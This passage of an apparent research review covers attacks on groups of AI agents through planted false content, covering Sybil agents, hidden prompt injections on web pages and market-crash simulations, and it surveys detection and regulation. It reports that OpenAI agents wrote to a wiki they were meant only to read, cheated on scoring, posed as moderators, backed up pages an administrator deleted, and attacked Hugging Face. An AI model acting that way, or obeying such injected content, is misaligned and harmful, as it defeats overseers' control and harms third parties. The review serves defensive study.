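*Believed but Not Said* (2026) places Sybil agents in a group chat with instructions to argue for one claim whenever the topic comes up, push back politely when others express doubt, and reinforce anyone who partly agrees. They may not invent citations, so they rely on persistence and apparent support. The study looks for changes in belief that don't show in the conversation, which a monitor that reads only the chat would miss.

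Honest agents can create false agreement too. Suppose one agent reports a false claim, a second cites the report and a third cites the second. An agent that counts mentions finds three supporters, though there is only one source. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traces such chains in teams of five agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. It records how many steps separate each mention from the original testimony. Software that kept this record during a discussion could count the three mentions as one.

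Blocking new false claims may not be enough once agents have stored earlier ones in memory. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies agents that promote fabricated claims and argues that a defence must also correct beliefs that have already formed.

### What lasts after the attacker leaves

The effect faded in Magistrali and Shani's experiment after they replaced six planted agents with honest ones, following either 5 or 30 rounds of pressure. In both cases, dismissals were back at about 53% by the end of the next 30 rounds, close to their level before the attack.

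The return was less stable when the researchers removed the planted agents without replacing them. All four groups recovered within nine rounds, but each was captured again for a time about 50 rounds after the removal. This may have been ordinary fluctuation, since only six agents were left.

Short memories explain only part of the recovery. Each agent has about two meetings per round and remembers its last five, so it forgets the planted agents within about three rounds. But in another experiment, agents with equally short memories kept the same habit indefinitely.

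Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list. On three of the four models, the whole group settled on one name within 15 rounds. The group then kept using that name until the researchers planted more than a critical number of agents that always chose another name, at which point everyone switched to the new one.

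The critical share ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name. In a similar experiment with people, it was 25%. Some groups were therefore very easy to tip, and researchers can learn little about one model by testing another.

The two experiments differ in how strongly agents follow each other. Security monitors consider the alert as well as each other's decisions, and the alert doesn't change. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted model, if dismissals rise 10 points above normal, agents respond with a rise of about 5 points, then about 2, and the disturbance fades. Agents choosing a name have no similar fixed evidence to consider, because one name is as good as another. In one of Ashery and colleagues' tests, agents that had just matched a partner repeated the name 99% of the time. A newly imposed name should therefore last after the planted agents leave.

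The critical value is 1, as with R in the spread condition. If a 10-point rise leads to a further rise of more than 10 points, the group can move to a new state and stay there. Magistrali and Shani estimate that the strongest possible response in their model is 0.90, but the margin of error extends slightly above 1. These monitors are therefore likely, but not certain, to recover.

In the stag hunt, the damage to cooperation would probably last after the planted player left, at least for some models. El Mir and colleagues did not remove the player, but Mixtral and DeepSeek almost never hunted stag again once the player had deceived them. If these models still distrusted the group after the player left, their own choices would keep cooperation from recovering.

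The number of agents an attacker needs also depends on how well connected those agents are. In the experiments on monitors and names, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network, using choice patterns taken from four language models. In the most uneven network, the typical attacker had to control 3% of the agents if those were the best connected, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

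The 3% includes practically every major hub. Judging by the number of connections in each group, the planted agents fill roughly one in six places in the population's conversations in all three cases. An attacker with new accounts would normally start at the edge of the network and need about 3,500 of them. Taking over 300 established hubs would have the same effect, so the hubs need the most protection. For most of the models, the networks were also easier to tip than a population where everyone could meet, so experiments without a network can make agents look more resistant than they are.

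## Observations of deployed agents: what has happened so far

Outside the laboratory, people have planted web pages to mislead AI agents and, in separate incidents, hundreds of agents have acted together on messages they could all read. There is still no confirmed case of an outsider publishing content that made many AI agents cause harm together.

The table divides the attack into five parts and shows which of them each incident contained.

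| Incident | Hostile intent | Public content | Many agents reached | Correlated action | Collective harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that direct agents to pay a scammer, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Propaganda sites that chatbots repeat, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Chatbots that only answer questions | Partly | Not shown |
| Four accounts that flooded Moltbook, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Not shown | Clutter on one site |
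| OpenAI agents that shared answers on a wiki, May and June 2026 | No outside attacker | Yes | Probably | Yes | Cheating, and clutter on the wiki |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, July 2026 | No outside attacker | No | About 1,200 | About 700 | Yes |

A small attack could have gone unnoticed, because each agent's log would only show it following its instructions. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore better evidence against large attacks than against small ones.

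### Web pages written for agents

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents were more likely to find their pages, and hid instructions where human visitors would not see them. One page imitated the documentation for a piece of programming software. In its hidden text, the attackers told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and the attackers used it to tell agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

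Zscaler then sent its own test agent to the pages, running it on 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as genuine when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model rated the fake one as genuine.

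These tests don't show how many real agents visited the pages or paid. The campaigns also relied mainly on prompt injection, and each owner would lose $3 whether or not any other agent paid.

The campaigns show that attackers already work to get their content in front of agents, the step Wang and Saxena's imagined attacker depends on most. The DeBank result also supports corroboration as a defence, though it was an easy case because an agent could compare the fake site with the real one. When a false report of an arrest appears, an agent may have nothing to compare it with for several minutes.

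### State propaganda and chatbots

State propaganda resembles the attack more closely in one way, because it plants false claims instead of instructions. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In August 2025 Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that, in a smaller test, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

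Much of the disagreement is about which questions to ask the chatbots. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network's sites mostly when better sources on a topic are scarce. Both teams chose their own prompts, so neither measured how often ordinary users see the false claims.

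If the scarcity explanation is right, an attacker would do better with a story about an obscure company than with one about Apple. But these tests involved chatbots answering questions, and a wrong answer does no collective harm until many people or agents act on it.

### Moltbook and the four accounts

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit but meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Screenshots of agents founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity made international news, and the site looked like a rare chance to watch a large population of agents influence one another.

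*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analysed fourteen days of activity and found that four accounts had written about 131,000 comments, or 32% of the total, almost all of them on February 5. On average, the four accounts commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for comments in general. When two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed within 12 seconds.

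Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with automated scripts, which would make this a kind of Sybil attack. The timing is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence that one person ran all the accounts. Li acknowledges that the accounts' comments were more varied than those of a typical account, which counts against this conclusion. However, one person could have produced that variety by giving a language model many different prompts.

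The purpose of the comments is also unclear. The accounts mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment would be easy to see, so the operator may just have wanted attention. Other users' motives were clearer. Li cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian institute, that 2.6% of the site's content contained prompt injections.

In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, planted agents that made up a third of the group shifted the others' choices, so a third of the conversation could be enough to influence other agents. But the planted agents all pushed the same choice, while the comments on Moltbook varied widely. The number of comments also isn't evidence that they changed any other agent's behaviour.

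Messages on Moltbook rarely started long exchanges. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back only about 1% of the time. Under the epidemic formula, this suggests that few messages would have kept spreading, although an agent can act on a post or repeat it elsewhere without replying.

An attacker may not need replies, however. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents happened when one of them commented on a new post with fewer than ten votes. Agents evidently read posts that were not yet popular, which supports the idea that false content can reach them through a feed without anyone sharing it, at least on a site that shows them the newest posts.

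Moltbook is less useful as evidence of how agents behave by themselves, because people were heavily involved. The security company Wiz found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate autonomous accounts from those influenced by people by measuring how regularly each account posted, assuming that agents follow a schedule and people interrupt it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15% as autonomous and 55% as influenced by people, and left the rest undecided. These percentages are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened after a 44-hour shutdown of the site, which is Li's main check on the method. It first reports that accounts run by people returned sooner because autonomous agents needed their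 owners to log them in again, but later reports that autonomous agents returned sooner because they didn't need this help.

The most visible financial effect seems to have come from people's reactions to the agents. The price of a cryptocurrency connected with the excitement rose by 1,800%, and Li attributes this rise to the public's readiness to believe that the agents had become conscious.

### A public wiki as a message board

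A few months later, agents did change their behaviour because of content they shared on a public site. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026 by four researchers, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents made on an old German wiki, mostly in May and June. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly confirmed the agents were its own.

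The agents had to look up facts on the web and answer a series of questions, some within about a minute. Their developers meant them only to read the internet, but the agents found a way to write to the wiki. They first posted lists of useful links, and later asked each other for answers and pooled their results. Activity rose sharply on June 16 and stopped abruptly on June 22, the day after visitors with OpenAI-related internet addresses first appeared on the site.

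The agents used this content to cheat on their tasks, and no outsider had planted it. Still, the incident shows that many agents can find the same obscure page and act on what others have written there. If an attacker had added a wrong answer to the wiki, every agent that trusted the page might have submitted it. Some agents posed as the site's moderators, so the name on a post was not a reliable sign of who had written it.

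Removing the content was not easy either. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages, one agent noticed and made a backup that would survive longer. A publisher that withdraws a false story could face a similar problem if agents have already copied it into their own notes or messages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents acting together took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of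 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of the agents that joined had received exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way because of a design mistake. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring instead, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents were also acting on a false belief. They had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but thought they couldn't use them because a research paper about the exercises had led them to expect that the scoring system would also check how they had found each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the system would have accepted the answers. Agents on the message board passed the belief on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents then worked on ways to defeat the check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that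 work.

The sequence resembles an attack with a false public signal, although nobody meant to mislead the agents. The agents drew a wrong conclusion from a public document, repeated it to each other and caused harm together. In the theory's terms, this was partly shared deception, since an agent that learned the truth could have handed in its answer and stopped. That agent would still have been cheating, and METR did not test whether a correction would have prevented the attack.

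Influence within the group was uneven. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Passaro and colleagues' simulations suggest that well-connected agents of this kind are the most valuable targets for an attacker. Some agents also risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to gain information for the rest.

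The incident differs from a systemic trap in two ways. The messages were on an internal service, where an outsider could not simply have posted them. The agents also knew that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, so their records showed clear misconduct, unlike the records in the trading example.

METR's figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand very long records, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The four researchers behind collusion.wiki think the agents on the wiki were probably a separate group.

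Their timeline also records a smaller incident between July 4 and 6, when agents overloaded an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software, and it failed. No attacker caused this, though it is the kind of overload a congestion trap is meant to cause.

### How much money agents control

The number of agents that can trade is growing quickly from a small base. Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, a technology news site, and more than 150,000 by September. The September figure equals about 0.5% of Robinhood's customer count, which The Information reports as 27.7 million.

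These accounts hold little money. In October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that they contained more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly $1,700 for each of 150,000 accounts. The real average is probably lower because customers have had time to open more accounts since September.

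The small balances make a crash harder to cause than the number of accounts suggests. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, each agent managed $30,000 of shares, about 18 times the average Robinhood account. The 200 agents that usually crashed the market held $6 million, the same as 3,600 average accounts. The 1,500 agents in their deeper market held $45 million, equal to 18% of the total in Robinhood's agent accounts.

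Smaller accounts also place smaller orders. In the simulation, splitting up the sales prevented crashes with 200 agents, so thousands of small sales may do less damage than a few hundred large ones of the same total value. For now, Robinhood's agents could probably crash only a thinly traded stock, and only if a sizeable share of their money was in it.

Large accounts, which averages hide, and other companies' customers could add to the effect. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Webull, Public.com and eToro offer similar services and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced its own in June. Tenev said that use of Robinhood's agents was accelerating and that the company would start round-the-clock share trading by the end of the year. Fewer people trade at night, so the same sales would probably move prices further then.

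Professional firms control far more money but seem to give agents less freedom. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A planted story could still distort the research that people at these firms rely on, but a person would have a chance to question it.

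Shopping and booking agents are harder to count, partly because many still don't buy anything. Breeden says that consumers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations, while people complete the purchases themselves. An invented safety scare could change what thousands of agents recommend, but it would reduce a company's sales only if the agents' users followed the advice. Technology companies, payment system operators and merchants are working to automate the purchases too.

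### What authorities have done

The Bank of England has been studying the risk that agents will act alike, and its concern grew during 2026. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The committee expected AI risks to increase, perhaps quickly, as financial firms used more advanced systems.

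In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations focused on herding. Breeden's speech describes experiments with Germany's central bank and the research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The experiments are meant to show which features of an agent's design make it follow the crowd.

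Breeden also asked whether markets need new circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank had maintained for years that existing rules were enough, but Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift in the Bank's approach. These questions and experiments placed no new limits on what agents may do.

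The speech treats deliberate attacks mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Its section on trading covers agents that respond alike to the same trigger, but not who might create that trigger. The researchers could use the same simulations to test the effect of a deliberate trigger by planting a false report and varying how many agents see it.

In June, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors. In separate questions, they asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents trained on similar data would herd, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information, prompt injections or social media rumours. The attack combines these two risks, but the members did not ask what would happen if one false story reached many similar agents.

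According to Foster and Sherman's letter, brokers state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents their customers connect. A broker that follows this policy would be unlikely to notice that many of its customers' agents had sold because of the same false report. Foster and Sherman ask whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as limits on order size and records of each transaction.

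Banks may also be poorly prepared to stop a faulty system. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software and information, which found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey covered banks, so it doesn't show what controls retail brokers have.

Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to reply by July 31. The elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) had found no public response by August 13.

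## Detection: telling an attack from true news and from ordinary herding

A broker or regulator watching for this attack would have to establish whether a piece of content is false, whether someone planted it, whether agents are reacting together, and whether the content caused their reaction. Each of these questions needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Why a "yes" leaves the other questions open |
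|---|---|---|
| Is the content false? | Company filings, a denial, reporters at other outlets | A newspaper may have named the wrong executive by mistake |
| Did someone plant it? | Account records, trades placed before the post | Agents may ignore it |
| Are agents reacting together? | Times, sizes and owners of orders | A real profit warning may have come out at the same moment |
| Did the content cause the reaction? | Replays with and without the content | True news causes sales too |

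Planted content can be true. For example, a short seller could publish an accurate but embarrassing document on a day when the market is weak. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that even truthful reports can steer a group of agents towards a false belief.

### What the text can reveal

A false report of an arrest can use the same words as a true one, so a filter that checks only the text and flags 95% of the false reports would also flag about 95% of the true ones. If one arrest report in twenty is false, about one flagged report in twenty is false too, so a flag doesn't help tell false reports from true ones.

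The cues that make a fake convincing don't distinguish it from true news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the arrest story stopped working without its attribution or its urgent wording, but genuine breaking news has both. A filter that blocked such language would also block the reports that owners most want their agents to read.

The argument covers only filters that examine each item in isolation. Such filters can still catch hidden instructions and careless fakes, such as a story that misnames the company's chief executive.

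### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because planted stories are rare. Suppose agents read 1,000,000 news items, of which 100 are planted, and a detector catches 95% of the planted items but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 95 planted items and 9,999 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 genuine items.

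Checking only the items that agents act on would make a larger share of alarms correct, but the selling would already have begun. If 1,000 items set off unusual trading and ten of them are planted, the same detector flags on average 9.5 planted items and 9.9 genuine ones, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. But genuine stories that set off unusual trading also resemble fakes the most. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, only 9% of its alarms are correct.

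A defence can look good just by blocking a lot of news, so Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate. They use their hierarchical pipeline of analysts as the standard for new defences. It stopped most attacks with almost no false alarms on ordinary news.

### Checking where a story came from

A detector can check a claim's provenance as well as its wording. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims that the issuer has signed, such as a company's filing with the SEC. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key published the text, but not that the text is true. If an unknown account signs its own post, the signature proves only that the account wrote it.

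Signatures could have stopped some of the four market hoaxes. Jakob did not work for Emulex, so he could not have signed the fake release with the company's key, and the pranksters who imitated Eli Lilly could not have signed as that company either. The hijackers of the Associated Press's account might still have succeeded, because software that signs everything an account posts would have signed their tweet. An agent that required an official signature would have ignored the Pentagon image, but it would also have ignored the first eyewitness reports of a real explosion.

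Signatures work worst for news that a company would rather hide, such as its chief executive's arrest, because the company has little reason to sign a prompt announcement. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the first reports of true events often lack such backing, and that the infrastructure for this defence doesn't exist yet.

Provenance records would also help after an attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that current agents lack a reliable record of the evidence for the claims they act on. They propose storing each claim with its sources and adding a "cognitive firewall" that limits or rejects belief changes with weak evidence and strong signs of manipulation. A fake arrest report with a named source might still pass unless the firewall checked that source independently.

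### When a second source adds nothing

Corroboration depends on independent sources. Suppose an outlet that does its own reporting would carry 80% of true stories of a certain kind and 5% of false ones. Each confirmation from such an outlet multiplies the odds that the story is true by 16. If the odds start even, one confirmation makes the story 94% likely to be true, and two make it 99.6% likely. If the second outlet copied the first, the probability stays at 94%, no matter how many others copy it.

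Li and colleagues call the deliberate version of this problem manufactured consensus. In their example, a group of agents working for a seller bids and comments in an online auction, and a genuine buyer infers that the item must be scarce. Yang and colleagues add that agreement can make evidence look stronger than it is even among honest agents, if they share a model or a source.

A monitor could look for signs of copying, such as shared phrases, images or links. But early in a story it may have nothing to compare, because even a true scoop starts with one outlet. In the Pentagon case, prices reached their low about 18 minutes before the fire department's denial. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stricter confirmation before the market opens and after it closes, when few people trade and a false story could move prices further.

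### Signs that agents are reacting together

Measuring how agents react to news is easier than establishing whether the news is true. If 10,000 agents decide independently and each has a 10% chance of selling in a given hour, about 1,000 will sell, with a standard deviation of 30. Sales by 1,500 agents would be almost 17 standard deviations above the average, too many to explain by chance.

True news, such as a real profit warning, could produce the same correlation as an attack because it also reaches many agents at once and gives them all the same reason to sell. A monitor that looks for correlated positions will therefore raise alarms on days when companies publish their results, whether or not anyone is attacking.

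Some of the methods market regulators use look for fake orders, which a trader cancels before anyone can accept them, or for trades that people make with themselves to inflate volume. These methods can miss an attack that uses a planted story because, as Wang and Saxena point out, the agents respond by placing genuine orders for their owners. A false post just before the market closes could distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings, without any fake trades.

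The timing of posts can reveal that accounts are under shared control. On Moltbook, Li found a median gap of 12 seconds between comments by the four most active accounts across 877 posts, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li had no confirmed list of who ran each account to check this result against, and the method can't distinguish a hostile operator from someone running a harmless test.

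Operators can also change their timing. Li reports that the four accounts later posted in batches less than a second apart, but this figure may not be comparable to the earlier one because it seems to measure the time between any consecutive comments. Another account typically commented every three seconds. Li concludes that platforms should look for unusual patterns in general instead of a specific interval. Comparing accounts would also miss the 39% of comments in the data that had no author's name.

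Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for coordinated accounts on human social media. They compare timing, language and connections, and treat groups of accounts that are much more alike than ordinary users as suspicious. Li warns that these methods assume the task is to separate people from bots, so they don't transfer directly to a site where every account belongs to an agent. Ordinary agents on Moltbook behaved alike in one respect, because the site's standard instructions told them to wait at least four hours between visits.

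Such methods could help find a Sybil attack. They would not help if the attacker publishes a single post, because there is no group of senders to find. The agents that sell in response might look like a coordinated group, although they have separate owners and are the victims.

Competition authorities use similar methods to look for price-fixing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes statistical screens that search for unusually similar prices or for bidders that seem to take turns winning. Regulators routinely use screens in wholesale electricity markets. In public procurement, machine-learning versions reliably separated competitive bidding from collusion when researchers tested them on data from known cartels. Some worked in countries other than the one their training data came from, and some worked even when only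 part of the group colluded.

The procurement screens were developed using data from known cartels, but nobody has a comparable collection of systemic traps. A screen also can't show why prices moved together. Shops whose agents raised prices after reading a falsified demand index could look just like shops that had secretly agreed to raise them. Authorities therefore use screens to choose cases for a closer audit.

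### Tracing a cascade between agents

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, present a monitor for teams of agents that exchange messages and share memory and tools. After each turn, CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict what another does next, beyond what the other agent's own history predicts. It puts these estimates in a matrix and calculates the strength of the two main patterns of influence, λ₁ and λ₂ (the matrix's two largest singular values). The gap between them is

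g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.

In normal teamwork, one pattern dominates and the gap stays wide, but in a cascade, total influence grows while the gap narrows. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.8, the gap g shrinks from 0.70 to 0.27. CASPIAN raises an alarm immediately if, in addition, a strong enough path connects the agents and influence either shifts abruptly or spreads across several channels, such as messages and memory. Otherwise it watches for 1/g turns, which rounds up to four in this example. It raises an alarm if the warning signs are present in at least half of those turns and such a shift or spread occurs.

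Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 with an attack and 169 without, and ran each in four agent frameworks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks overall. The table compares it with other methods in AutoGen, one of the four frameworks.

| Method | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, which checks messages for malicious content | 28% |
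| Language model that reads the last ten turns | 61% |
| BlindGuard, which analyses the network of messages | 65% |
| Language model that reads the whole record afterwards | 71% |
| CASPIAN | 87% |

The results are less consistent for another framework, in which agents debate. CASPIAN's detection rate there is 84% in the comparison with other methods, but only 72% to 76% in the separate results for each type of attack.

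A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for routine use. If ten of 10,000 runs contain an attack, CASPIAN would raise about eight correct alarms and 500 false ones. CASPIAN needs detailed records of the agents' messages, memory and tool use. Venkatesh and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who try to evade it.

More importantly, CASPIAN traces influence that passes between agents. Agents at different brokers that read the same headline don't send each other anything, so there would be no path to trace. Even within a team, CASPIAN could misclassify a shared cause as influence. If one agent reads a headline ten seconds before another and both sell, the first sale helps predict the second, although neither agent affected the other.

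### Did the content cause the reaction?

An investigator can test whether a report caused an agent's trade by running the agent again without the report. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives an invented example. An agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia and stores a favourable belief about the company. It buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. Checking only for trades soon after the headline would miss both purchases, but rerunning the agent without the headline or the stored belief would show whether it still made them.

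Replays require detailed records, and the survey reports that no study of trading agents has recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Companies also update the models they host, so the version that made the trade may no longer be available. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, investigators would need to replay each decision several times. Asking the agent why it traded is easier but less reliable, since its stated reasons may differ from what produced the decision.

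Teams of agents are harder to analyse. In one test on failed runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. CASPIAN identified the agent where a cascade began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework, but it identified all three of the origin, the main amplifier and the main go-between in only 33% to 51%.

Replaying agents one at a time also misses their effect on each other through prices. An agent may sell because the price fell, and the price may have fallen because other agents read the report. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the whole system with and without a particular link between agents. If the harm is the same without the link, the link did not matter. If the harm is smaller, the link amplified it, and if the harm disappears, the link was necessary.

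Investigators can't rerun a real market, but they could compare agents that saw the report with similar agents whose news software left it out. If both groups sold at the same rate before the price moved, something other than the report probably caused the sales.

### Why one firm can't see the whole attack

Agents' choices can be so weakly correlated that one firm would barely notice, yet still produce large swings across the market. If N agents each have a probability p of selling and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the number that sell is

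N p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

With 10,000 agents, p = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 300, ten times what it would be if the agents were independent. For a broker with only 100 of these agents, it is about 4.2 instead of 3, a difference that is easy to mistake for chance.

Each firm also sees a different part of the process. A broker sees its customers' orders but may not see the news that their agents read. The company that runs a model sees the text that agents send to it, but not every order or the agents that use rival models. An exchange sees the orders in a stock but may not know which came from AI agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that existing records still show what an agent ordered but no longer show why.

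Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much authority anyone has over the agents. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents and can monitor the whole system. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, which could require each to keep compatible records. The third is the open internet, where a planted post would normally appear and no central authority can require such records.

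A regulator could combine records from brokers, exchanges and model companies. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* treats examining many agents at once as an unsolved problem, and proposes a separate auditing agent that works only from records it can't change. If firms also used a common incident report that included the suspicious text, its arrival time, the model version and the resulting orders, a regulator could match incidents that seemed minor to each firm.

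Yang and colleagues warn that wider monitoring concentrates sensitive information and control. Idowu and colleagues note that firms can collude more easily when they can monitor each other's prices, which is a reason to send detailed records to a regulator rather than to competitors. Idowu and colleagues also propose rewarding agents that report collusion, but this would do little against a planted story, because the agents that sell in response have no secret agreement to reveal.

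More monitors won't necessarily catch more attacks if they all use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee derive a "detection floor", a level of missed events that adding monitors can't reduce. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of attacks, and half of those misses are due to a weakness in its model. Extra monitors on that model might catch the other half, but together they would still miss 10% of all attacks. If the trading agents use the same model too, a story that fools the agents may also fool the monitors.

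### Finding the attacker and deciding who pays

Ordinary financial records may identify an attacker more easily than the agents' behaviour does. Jakob had traded Emulex shares through a broker, and the FBI arrested him within a week. A vandal who makes no trades would leave less evidence. If the attacker uses AI agents to spread the story, banning those agents may not work for long. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost.

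Telling an attack from an accident matters even when the damage is the same, because past accidents may be a poor guide to how often attacks will occur. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental fault as a shock that reaches many agents at a random time, whereas an attacker chooses the target and the moment. In their analysis, a group of agents that share an AI model becomes a more attractive target as it grows, if the attacker's gain also grows and the cost of the attack doesn't.

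Existing rules only partly settle who is responsible. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the European Union's markets regulator holds investment firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from other companies. This is easier to apply to a firm that trades for itself than to a retail customer who connects an outside agent to a brokerage account. US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

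After a crash in which every agent followed its rules, each owner could argue that their own small sale did not move the price and that the report looked credible. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties may be unfair to organisations that did not program the joint behaviour, and may discourage useful coordination. A regulator could avoid proving which sale caused the crash by asking whether each firm took reasonable precautions, such as limiting trades on unconfirmed news.

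Firms may not take enough precautions voluntarily. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, connected firms underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage one firm's failure can do to the rest of the system.

### Limiting damage without identifying the attack

Trading halts and position limits respond to prices and positions, so they can work without anyone deciding whether a report is true or who wrote it. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, these controls prevented crashes even when the check for a second source failed for half of the agents. They can also reduce the harm from an honest mistake or an overreaction to true news.

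Another option is to cap how far one unconfirmed report can change an agent's position, as Wang and Saxena propose. They expect developers to adopt a cap sooner than signed news, because it needs no new public infrastructure. For example, the cap might let an agent sell only a tenth of its shares before a report is confirmed and the rest afterward. In their simulated market, 200 agents with 300 shares each would then sell 6,000 shares at first instead of 60,000.

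But such a cap costs the owner money when the news is true. Suppose an agent holds $30,000 of shares and reads a report that will lower the price by 20% if it is true. Selling everything before the fall saves $6,000, while selling a tenth saves $600. Suppose also that selling everything costs $1,500 if the report is false. The owner then does better on average by selling everything, unless more than 80% of such reports are false.

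That calculation assumes the agent can sell before the price falls, which most agents can't if they all try at once. Each owner may therefore prefer no cap, even though the group would be better off if everyone had one. Brokers or regulators would probably have to impose it.

Limits are also less useful outside financial markets. A website can restrict how many requests it accepts, but if shopping agents stop recommending a product because of an invented safety scare, there is no sudden price fall to trigger a halt. Some harm may happen in a single step, before any control can respond. Nagaraj and Lee argue that better detection could push attackers towards this kind of harm.

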